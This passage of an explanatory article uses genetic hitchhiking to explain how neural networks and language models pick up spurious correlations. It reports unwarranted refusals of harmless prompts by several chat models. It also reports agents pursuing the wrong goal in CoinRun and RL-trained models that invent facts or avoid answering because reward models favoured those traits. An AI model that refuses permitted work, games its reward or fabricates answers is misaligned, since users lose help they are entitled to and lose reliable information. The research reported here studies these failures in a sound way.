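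Ground is a passenger because it adds nothing to what shape can achieve alone. Its selection gradient is zero, and all of its covariance with the target comes from its correlation with shape. But its weight doesn't rise in quite the same way as a hitchhiking allele. Early in training, the weight on shape is too small, and raising the weight on ground lowers the loss by compensating for this until shape has its full weight.

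Photographs in which the ground doesn't match the animal act like recombination, because only they distinguish the two features. The weight on ground slowly decays at a rate of 1 minus the correlation, or 0.2 here, so it halves every 3.5 units of *t*. If the ground matched the animal in 99% of photographs, the correlation would be 0.98, and the weight on ground would peak at 0.47 and then take 35 units to halve.

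With a correlation of exactly 1, training can't separate the features. Both weights rise together to 0.5 and stay there, and for a cow on sand the model outputs 0, which favours neither answer. The split depends on the scale of the features. If ground were +2 or −2 instead of +1 or −1, its derivative would be twice as large, and the weights would end at 0.2 for shape and 0.4 for ground. Ground would then contribute 0.8 to the output and shape only 0.2, so the model would label a cow on sand as a camel. Biologists face the same problem. *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection*, a 1987 review of Lande and Arnold's method, notes that nearly perfect correlation between traits can seriously complicate conclusions about which of them selection acts on.

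### A shortcut that training keeps

In the first example, the model could read the core feature perfectly. Now suppose a model estimates how ill patients are. The core feature is the state of the lungs, which an X-ray shows imprecisely. The spurious feature is the urgency that staff assigned to the scan, which at this hospital closely follows the doctors' impression of the patient.

Let the severity of the illness have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The lung reading equals the severity plus random noise with variance 1, and the urgency rating equals the severity plus separate noise with variance 0.25. Both features have a covariance of 1 with the target, and their own variances are 2 and 1.25. The equation *S* = *P* × *β* becomes

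1 = 2 × (lung weight) + 1 × (urgency weight)

1 = 1 × (lung weight) + 1.25 × (urgency weight),

with the solution 1/6, or 0.17, for the lungs and 2/3, or 0.67, for urgency.

These weights give an average squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.50 for the best model that uses only the lungs, so the urgency rating cuts the training error by two thirds. The rating is a shortcut with a large selection gradient. It carries information about the illness that the X-ray lacks, even though urgency doesn't make anyone ill.

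Then a second hospital adopts the model, and staff there assign urgency by order of arrival. If the ratings vary as much as before but are now independent of severity, the error rises to about 1.28. A model that always guessed the average would have an error of 1, and the model that used only the lungs would still have 0.50.

Longer training makes this worse. The weight on the lungs peaks at about 0.29 near *t* = 1, when the weight on urgency is 0.43. After that, the weight on urgency keeps rising towards 0.67 while the weight on the lungs falls to 0.17. In the cow example, further training moved weight from the spurious feature to the core feature, and here it does the reverse. In both cases training ends at the weights that best predict the training targets.

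### Why classifiers unlearn slowly

Squared error corrects a passenger quickly because it penalises outputs that are too high as well as too low. Classification networks usually train on logistic loss (also called cross-entropy), which never penalises too much confidence in the right answer. For a target of +1 or −1, let the margin *m* be the target × the output, which is positive when the model is right. Logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)), which keeps falling as *m* grows, but ever more slowly.

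Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, solved the case of two features exactly for the exponential loss e^(−*m*), which behaves much like logistic loss and is easier to analyse. If the spurious feature matches the target in a share *p* of examples, its weight is

*g* = ½ × [ln(1 + 2*pt*) − ln(1 + 2(1 − *p*)*t*)],

and the weight on the core feature is the same expression with a plus sign between the logarithms. Setting *p* to 0.9 gives the cow photographs again, so the two losses can be compared directly by the weight on ground as a fraction of the weight on shape:

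| *t* | Squared error | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Exponential loss needs about six million units of *t* to reach the fraction that squared error reaches in 10. The weight on ground keeps rising towards ½ × ln 9, or about 1.10, where the push from the 90% of photographs that match balances the push from the 10% that don't. Its share shrinks only because the weight on shape keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of *t*. Each photograph's gradient shrinks as its margin grows, so the model learns the correlation in its first few updates, when gradients are large, and the smaller gradients that follow dilute it slowly.

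Endless training would eventually remove the spurious feature's influence in this example, but Nagarajan and colleagues found a reason it may not with real images. Under these losses, a linear classifier approaches the one with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. On image data, the weights needed to reach that margin with core features alone grow with the number of images, perhaps because larger collections contain more hard cases. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the background for the many images where it matches the label and fitting the core features mainly to the few where it doesn't.

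They proved that the weight on a spurious feature of +1 or −1 is at least about 1 − 2√*k*, where *k* is the size of the core weights needed for the mismatched images alone, divided by the size needed for all images. If *k* is 1/16, the spurious weight is at least 0.5. Swapping the background then lowers the margin by at least 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the entire margin of the hardest examples. The classifier relies on the spurious feature however long training lasts, even though the core feature can predict every target perfectly.

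### Gradient starvation

As a model learns to use one feature, the gradient for learning others shrinks. Under logistic loss, each example's gradient is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer, which starts at 50%. Once the model has used the grass in a photograph of a cow to raise the probability of "cow" to 95%, that photograph contributes only a tenth as much to the gradient of every weight, including the weight on shape.

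*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) then gave an exact definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. It proves that this happens in training with cross-entropy loss whenever two coupled features differ in strength, for a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters.

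In a small experiment in the same paper, a slight change in the data was enough to cause starvation. A network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When a straight line couldn't quite separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and the Adam optimiser made no difference, but a penalty on large outputs restored the curved boundary. This supports the explanation, because the penalty stops the network from becoming so confident that the gradients vanish. Ignoring weaker features isn't always harmful, and it can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature remains reliable.

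Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated how much a learned spurious feature slows the learning of the core feature. Suppose the ground matches the animal in 90% of photographs, and part of the network already predicts the animal from the ground with 90% confidence. The photographs that match each leave an error of 0.1, and the 10% that don't each leave an error of 0.9. The average error is 0.18, compared with 0.5 in an untrained network, so the core feature gets 36% of the gradient it would otherwise have. In general the fraction is 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of photographs in which the ground matches. This is about 4% when the ground matches in 99% of photographs and zero when it always matches. The network can still learn the core feature slowly as long as some examples disagree. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, networks eventually learned it perfectly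 even when the spurious feature matched in 99% of examples.

### The head start of simple features

Gradient starvation favours whichever feature the network learns first, which is often the simplest one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with it. They built examples from 50 numbers, each of which predicted the class perfectly. The first number needed a boundary with only one piece, and each of the others needed four.

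The experimenters shuffled some of the numbers between examples to find out which ones a trained network relied on, much as Andersson swapped tail feathers between widowbirds. Shuffling the simple number reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex ones changed almost nothing. In another version, they added noise so that the simple number could give at most 95% accuracy while the complex ones still allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple number, so their error was higher than it could have been, even on the kind of data they were trained on.

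These results depended on artificial data, partly because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) gave a rigorous definition in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and proved the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

Qiu and colleagues used parities to vary how simple each feature was. The parity of several inputs, each +1 or −1, is their product, so a network needs all of them to compute it. The core feature was the parity of one set of inputs, and the spurious feature was the parity of a smaller set. At the start of training, each additional input in a parity weakens its gradient by a factor of about the square root of the total number of inputs, or about tenfold when there are 100. A strongly correlated spurious parity of four inputs therefore starts with a far larger gradient than a core parity of ten. Simpler spurious features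 delayed learning of the core feature more, but even those nearly as complex as the core feature slowed it substantially.

Networks don't always learn spurious features before core ones. When Qiu and colleagues replaced parities with functions that a network can learn one piece at a time, the network learned both kinds of feature together.

All of these proofs simplify the network or its training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed a two-layer network with ordinary training on logistic loss from start to finish. The core feature is whether two inputs differ, which neither input reveals alone. The spurious feature is a third input that usually equals the target. In the proof, training has these stages:

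1. Within a very short time, every neuron's response to the spurious input has the sign that helps the prediction.
2. The spurious feature grows exponentially. The core feature can grow at a similar rate, but it begins with a much smaller push, weaker by about the square root of the number of inputs.
3. The network becomes confident on the examples in which the spurious feature is right. Growth of the spurious feature slows, and the gradient for the core feature shrinks exponentially.

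The network ends up right on nearly every example in which the spurious input matches the target and wrong on nearly all the rest. The same amount of data would be enough to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent. The proof covers only very strong correlations, in which the share of mismatched examples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

Two other papers support the idea that a few strong directions dominate early training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that very wide networks at first learn a spurious feature faster than the core feature if the spurious feature is both frequent and stronger. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), researchers trained a network, found the directions in which its weights were largest, and trained again while removing any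 movement along them. Networks then learned complex features that ordinary training had missed, so the data contained enough information to learn them.

### Why spurious features stay

Learning the core feature doesn't erase the spurious one. In Qiu and colleagues' networks, some neurons specialised in the spurious feature and others in the core feature, and the spurious group kept its weights long after the core group had learned its task. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same division in simulations with 100 inputs. With enough mismatched examples, several neurons learned the core feature after about 500 steps, but the network kept the spurious feature.

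Gradient descent reinforces a spurious feature because using it lowers the loss, as Qiu and colleagues' loss formula shows. In this example, the network's output is the sum of a core part and a spurious part, and the spurious feature matches the target in 90% of examples. Before the network has learned the core feature, the loss is lowest when the spurious part has a size of ln 9, or about 2.2. As the core part grows, the best size for the spurious part falls, but only to half of that, about 1.1. Nagarajan and colleagues' formula gives the same limit for the weight on ground.

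The limit is lower for weaker correlations. If the spurious feature matches the target in only 60% of examples, its best size falls to 0.2. When Qiu and colleagues trained networks on data with about that level of matching, the networks gradually lost the spurious feature as they learned the core one.

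## How much do trained networks rely on spurious features, and what stops them?

Gradient descent keeps a spurious feature that matches the target in most training examples, but formulas for small models don't show how much harm this does in practice. To find out, researchers test trained networks on examples where the correlation no longer holds. They have to choose which correlation to break, so nearly all the evidence comes from cases where someone already suspected a shortcut.

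### Birds, X-rays and coins

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a real dataset, called Waterbirds, that reproduces the cow and camel problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. About 240 of the 4,795 training images broke this pattern, and 56 of those showed a waterbird on land.

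A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of new images correctly when each combination of bird and background was weighted by its share of the training data, and 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations. Worst-group accuracy, the second figure, has become the standard measure of reliance on a spurious feature. A network that responded only to the background would score 95% on average and 0% in both mismatched groups, so this one was also using the bird.

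The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was larger for hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. In all these tests, the networks classified almost every training image correctly, including the exceptions. They fitted the 56 waterbirds on land but did not learn a rule that worked for new ones.

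Shortcuts also arise by accident. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied the design of several published systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from a single American hospital, so any feature that distinguished the sources also distinguished the diagnoses. On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

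Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size.

Testing at a different hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both the American and Spanish data, so a network could use it and still score well in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

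In reinforcement learning, a shortcut can replace the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards agents only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

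An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels where it was placed at random, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the entire difference.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then offered them a yellow gem and a red line, and the agents went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so only the designers' intentions made one of them spurious.

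### Language models

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text and then train it further on curated examples of good answers, a stage called post-training. The examples come from many datasets, each with its own quirks. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced odd behaviour in Tülu 3, an open model with published post-training data, to such quirks.

The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in those data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset, and Tülu 3 tends to answer elaborately worded questions with unrequested code. In one mathematics dataset, most answers use software that Tülu 3 can't run, and 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model wrote code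 for this software 50% more often, made up its output, and got more answers wrong.

They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a data-extraction task from Tülu 3's training. The model's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, a model with different post-training, showed only a minor change, which suggests that the training data is the cause.

The same team tested models that were current at the end of 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never answered "no" to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". To find more failures, the team used a program that wrote prompts, scored the answers for a particular fault, such as refusing a harmless request, and then wrote more prompts like the ones with the worst scores. All 75 prompts left at the end of the search for refusals produced an unwarranted refusal from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1,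 while 13% did so from Gemini 3 and 1% from Claude Opus 4.5.

Those 75 were the worst of tens of thousands of prompts, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet such failures. But when Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts from their searches, most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of answers. A spurious correlation is the likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed because the developers haven't published these models' training data.

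In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2, another open model, on 21,606 statements of fact in which they had planted a correlation between subject matter and grammar. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording gave no clue to the subject. When they swapped the patterns, for example by asking about countries in the pattern for genres, the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 94% to 40%. Replacing important words with their opposites while keeping the usual pattern left accuracy at 93%.

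Shaib and colleagues have weaker evidence from widely used models. When they asked GPT-4o to classify the mood of tweets, it scored 69% with familiar sentence patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones. But they couldn't see the model's training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. A model that has failed on a pattern once will probably fail on it again after a slight rewording, whatever the cause. They themselves call the result speculative.

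In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 five-option medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it (chance would give 20%). Without the image, its score fell to 32.0% when the researchers shuffled the answers, and to 20% when they replaced all the wrong answers with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5 had therefore been using the wrong answers as clues to the right one.

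Guessing from such clues is sensible when the image is missing, and a model may have seen these public questions in training. A better test is to replace the image with one that makes a different answer correct. When Gu and colleagues did this for 40 questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, although some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

### Has scale helped?

Researchers can compare model sizes within a family while keeping the training data the same. Tülu 3 has versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same curated examples. Murray and colleagues found that the smallest followed the spurious correlations most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them, and there was no obvious trend with size. In Shaib and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell by 51 percentage points in the model with 1 billion parameters, 41 in the 7 billion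 model and 54 in the 13 billion model.

Results for images are also mixed. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) used software diagrams whose arrows contradict what a reader would expect from the labels. On the simpler diagrams, larger versions of Qwen3 did better, but larger versions of InternVL3.5 did worse. On the harder diagrams, most of the larger open models did worse than the smallest, which had 2 billion parameters.

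Longer reasoning can increase reliance on spurious features. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted students' grades from data that included spurious features. The Claude models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, while the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini changed little. A few worked examples in the prompt fixed this for every model.

Newer models are still better in absolute terms. Gu and colleagues saw modest gains from one generation to the next even in their stricter tests, and Opus 4.5 avoided nearly all the refusals that the search found in smaller Claude models. But in the search for unnecessary code, 32% of the final prompts succeeded on Opus 4.5, compared with 28% on Haiku 4.5 and 15% on Sonnet 4.5. Scale alone hasn't reliably removed spurious features, and there is little reason to expect it to, because a larger network trained on the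 same data is exposed to the same correlations.

### Length and style in reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new ones. People choose the longer answer more often than not, so length correlates with the target. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that reward models can also favour exclamation marks, and treats paragraph breaks and bold text as further possible biases.

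On ordinary prompts, the effect of length seems modest. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five answers each and found a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward, so length accounts for about 10% of the variation in reward. The longest answer received the highest reward for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Even these figures overstate the bias if longer answers are sometimes better.

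*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems to separate length from quality. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words, and a wordy version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. The oldest model could not tell right from wrong when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually scored the wordy correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and often scored a shorter wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

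All five models also penalised doubt. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

Developers also use general language models to judge answers, and these models vary widely in their preference for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured this preference using lengthened answers, where positive scores mean the model favored the longer answer. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a stronger preference for length than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored +0.24.

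### Why benchmarks don't give a base rate

None of these percentages measures how common shortcuts are, because researchers build the tests to contain them. Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% in Waterbirds. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best models often relied on them. However, the researchers had selected those patterns because they mislead models.

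*BiasReducer* (2026) built one of its benchmarks from pairs of answers that people had compared, keeping only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this benchmark, so it can't detect the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found.

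A base rate would require a sample of datasets that nobody had picked for their shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* comes a little closer by testing four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative images. It found such differences in a widely used public collection but not in the three that medical professionals had curated. Four collections are too few to estimate a rate, and the three curated ones may contain other kinds of shortcuts.

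### Breaking the correlation with counterexamples

Counterexamples, in which the core and spurious features disagree, help training separate the two, much as recombination separates neighbouring alleles. But recombination does this whether or not anyone knows which allele is harmful, whereas most remedies for spurious features only work if someone has identified the feature first.

Sometimes a few counterexamples are enough to weaken a network's reliance on a spurious feature. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents became far more likely to go for the coin, and a larger share helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere. But mazes needed more variation. Agents trained to find cheese in one corner kept heading there until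 the cheese's possible locations covered quite a large area.

The number of distinct counterexamples probably matters as well as their share, which may be why 2% was enough in CoinRun while 5% left a large gap in Waterbirds. In a training set of 100,000 levels, the size that *CoinRun* used, 2% is 2,000 different levels. Waterbirds had 240 mismatched images, few enough for a network to memorise.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a wrong goal can survive training if counterexamples are too rare. Suppose the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal reduces the agent's reward in only a share *α* of levels. Its average reward then falls by at most *α*. Training never finds the very best agent, so suppose it stops at any agent whose average reward is within *ε* of the best. If *α* is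 no larger than *ε*, training can stop at an agent with the wrong goal. For example, if the coin moves in 0.5% of levels and training stops within 1% of the best average, an agent that always runs to the end may be good enough. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

Their remedy trains on the levels with the highest regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward possible in that level. If the agent ignores the coin, its regret is highest where the coin has moved, so it gets more of those levels until it learns to go for the coin. Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, which makes this method the closest to recombination. But the training system must generate levels that expose the shortcut and give the right reward in them. In experiments, current versions of the method prevented wrong goals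 better than training on random levels, but they sometimes failed.

Murray and colleagues tried counterexamples in a language model. About 250 prompts in Tülu 3's training data taught it to reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane, but the model also denied true ones, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these prompts, or adding questions about true inventions, reduced the false denials, and the retrained models still rejected over 90% of the false claims. The team had to trace the false denials to these prompts before they could fix the problem.

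Training on counterexamples can also help with correlations that aren't in the new data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, models that trained further on synthetic counterexamples did better on spurious patterns they hadn't seen, but their overall performance fell.

### Balancing the groups

When counterexamples are rare, developers can give them more weight in training. Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which divides the training examples into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss.

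With ordinary settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but made no difference on hair colour. The network could fit every training image, so the loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had nothing left to correct. A strong penalty on large weights prevented memorisation, and group DRO then reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on hair colour. The same penalty made ordinary training much worse, cutting worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 21.3%. Networks that could no longer memorise the rare exceptions got most of them wrong, because those errors barely affected the average loss.

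Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone must know the spurious feature. Approximate labels can work. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick, added four irrelevant attributes, and got a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on hair colour. That is lower than with the correct labels but about twice the 37.8% from ordinary training with the same penalty.

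A simpler method is to discard examples until all the groups are the same size. For Waterbirds, this leaves only about 224 of the 4,795 images, yet the network does better than when it trains on all of them. So few images are probably enough only because the network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### Retraining the last layer

Networks can learn a core feature but give it too little weight, so that a spurious feature overrides it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, almost the same as for a network trained on balanced data.

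Since this network had also trained on ImageNet, it may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test without ImageNet training, using images with a simple digit above a more complex picture. When the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of training images, the network's internal features still contained nearly all the information needed to classify the picture. Shah and colleagues found that a network's answers can depend entirely on the simplest feature, but such a network can still contain information about the complex one.

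To make use of that information, Kirichenko and colleagues kept all of the network except its last layer, which turns the features into an answer. They trained a new last layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. They compared the worst-group accuracy of several methods:

| Training method | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75% | 47% | 66% |
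| Groups cut to equal size | 89% | 86% | 69% |
| Group DRO | 91% | 89% | 78% |
| New last layer | 93% | 88% | 75% |

The last column shows results on a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" are the spurious feature. Ordinary training gives 75% on Waterbirds here instead of 60%, probably because of different settings. Retraining the last layer takes minutes and needs group labels only for the small set. Retraining lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps on data with the usual correlation.

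Retraining the last layer can only reweight features that the earlier layers have kept. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), where a digit matched the class in every training image, a new last layer raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, while a network without the shortcut reached 88%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard core features before the last layer, and that retraining on features from every layer worked better. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

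Balancing one set of groups doesn't protect against changes within them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most methods. Retraining the last layer also did much worse on coloured digits after a similar change. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They advise developers to choose the method that does best on the benchmark most like their own problem.

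Fein and colleagues applied a similar idea to reward models without retraining anything. They recorded each answer's activations, the list of numbers *h* that reaches the last layer. The average for wordy answers minus the average for concise ones gives a direction *p*, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every answer:

*h* (new) = *h* − (*p* · *h*) × *p*.

This reduced the biases about length, hedging and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. It requires pairs of examples that differ only in the unwanted property. It worked poorly on sycophancy (favouring answers that agree with the user) and on preferences for the writing style of particular models, which don't seem to lie along a single direction.

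Length is also hard to correct for because it isn't purely spurious: people sometimes prefer the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two ways to make reward depend less on length, one of which balances the training data. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people prefer the longer answer. The paper also warns that reward models rely on several correlated features at once, so correcting one can shift training pressure to another.

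## Can reinforcement learning spread a trait the reward never asked for?

A reward model can give higher scores to long answers because people tend to choose them. A trait can also spread without affecting the reward, which is the closest that training comes to genetic hitchhiking. This can happen because reinforcement learning usually gives each answer a single score and applies that score to everything in the answer.

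### One score for every word

Recall the model that wrote eight answers to an addition problem. Three were right, and two of the right answers and one of the wrong ones opened with a compliment. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, would handle them like this:

1. It gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48.
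2. It subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is +1.29 for a right answer and −0.77 for a wrong one.
3. It changes the parameters to raise or lower the logarithm of each answer's probability, with a force proportional to the advantage. That logarithm is a sum over the answer's tokens, so every token gets the same push.

The words "Great question!" in a right answer therefore get the same +1.29 as the digits of the sum. The values for the three answers with compliments add up to 1.29 + 1.29 − 0.77 = 1.81, so on balance this group of answers reinforces compliments.

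The traits in an answer are reinforced together, like genes on a chromosome without recombination. However, the model writes new answers at every step, and some of them will get the arithmetic right without complimenting the user. GRPO also compares answers only with other answers to the same question. If the model compliments users only on easy questions, which it always gets right, compliments correlate with correctness overall. But all eight answers to an easy question earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't reinforce the compliments.

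### The Price equation for a language model

The geneticist George Price published his equation in 1970, and Soubki and colleagues derived it for a model in training. Their population consists of pairs of a prompt *x* and an answer *a*, each with a probability Pr(*x*, *a*). Each pair has a trait score *s*, for example 1 if the answer contains a compliment and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level *T* is the average of *s* over the population.

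A training step changes the probabilities. Let *ω* be a pair's new probability divided by its old one. The new probabilities add up to 1, so the average of *ω* over the old population, written E[*ω*], is also 1. If the step also changes a pair's trait score by Δ*s*, the new trait level is E[*ω* × (*s* + Δ*s*)], and the change is

Δ*T* = E[*ωs*] − E[*s*] + E[*ω*Δ*s*].

Because E[*ω*] = 1, the first two terms equal E[*ωs*] − E[*ω*] × E[*s*], which is the definition of a covariance. Hence

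Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*].

The covariance is the selection term, which is the trait's selection differential with *ω* in place of relative fitness. In biology, the other term, transmission, covers differences between parents and their offspring. It is zero for a trait of the text, because an answer that contains a compliment does so whichever version of the model wrote it.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a question are right and contain a compliment, 20% are right without one, 10% are wrong with one, and 50% are wrong without one. A training step multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.15 and of every wrong answer by 0.9. Compliments then rise from 30% of answers to 0.2 × 1.15 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 32%. The whole increase of 0.02 equals the covariance between an answer's multiplier and whether it contains a compliment.

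### A trait the reward ignores

Now suppose compliments appear in 30% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The same step gives 0.12 × 1.15 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.30, so nothing changes. For a small step of size *η*, *ω* is roughly 1 + *η* × (reward − average reward), and the selection term becomes

Δ*T* ≈ *η* × Cov(reward, *s*).

If the trait is independent of reward among the answers to each question, the covariance between the two is zero, and training does not push the trait up or down on average.

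A trait that is independent of reward still gets random pushes, because each training step uses only a sample of answers. In a sample of 128, the trait will typically have a chance correlation with reward of about 0.09, equally likely to be positive or negative. These pushes largely cancel out over many steps, like the noisy derivatives of a parameter that helps as often as it hurts. A trait that disappears from the model's answers can't come back this way, much as a lost allele can't, because the method reinforces only answers that the model produces.

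In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models against two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, neither of which checked facts. Both reward models gave about the same score to answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion as to answers that didn't, and the trained models' tendency to follow such suggestions hardly changed.

Other traits did earn reward, and those spread. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97–100% of tests, compared with 83–95% before training. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence. The models trained against it usually explained how to look up the answer instead of giving one, and left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% and 21% before training.

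Three series of open models show a similar contrast. The share of their answers with headings, lists or other formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during training on preferences between answers, then stayed flat in the last stage, which rewarded results that a program could verify.

### A trait and a reward with a hidden common cause

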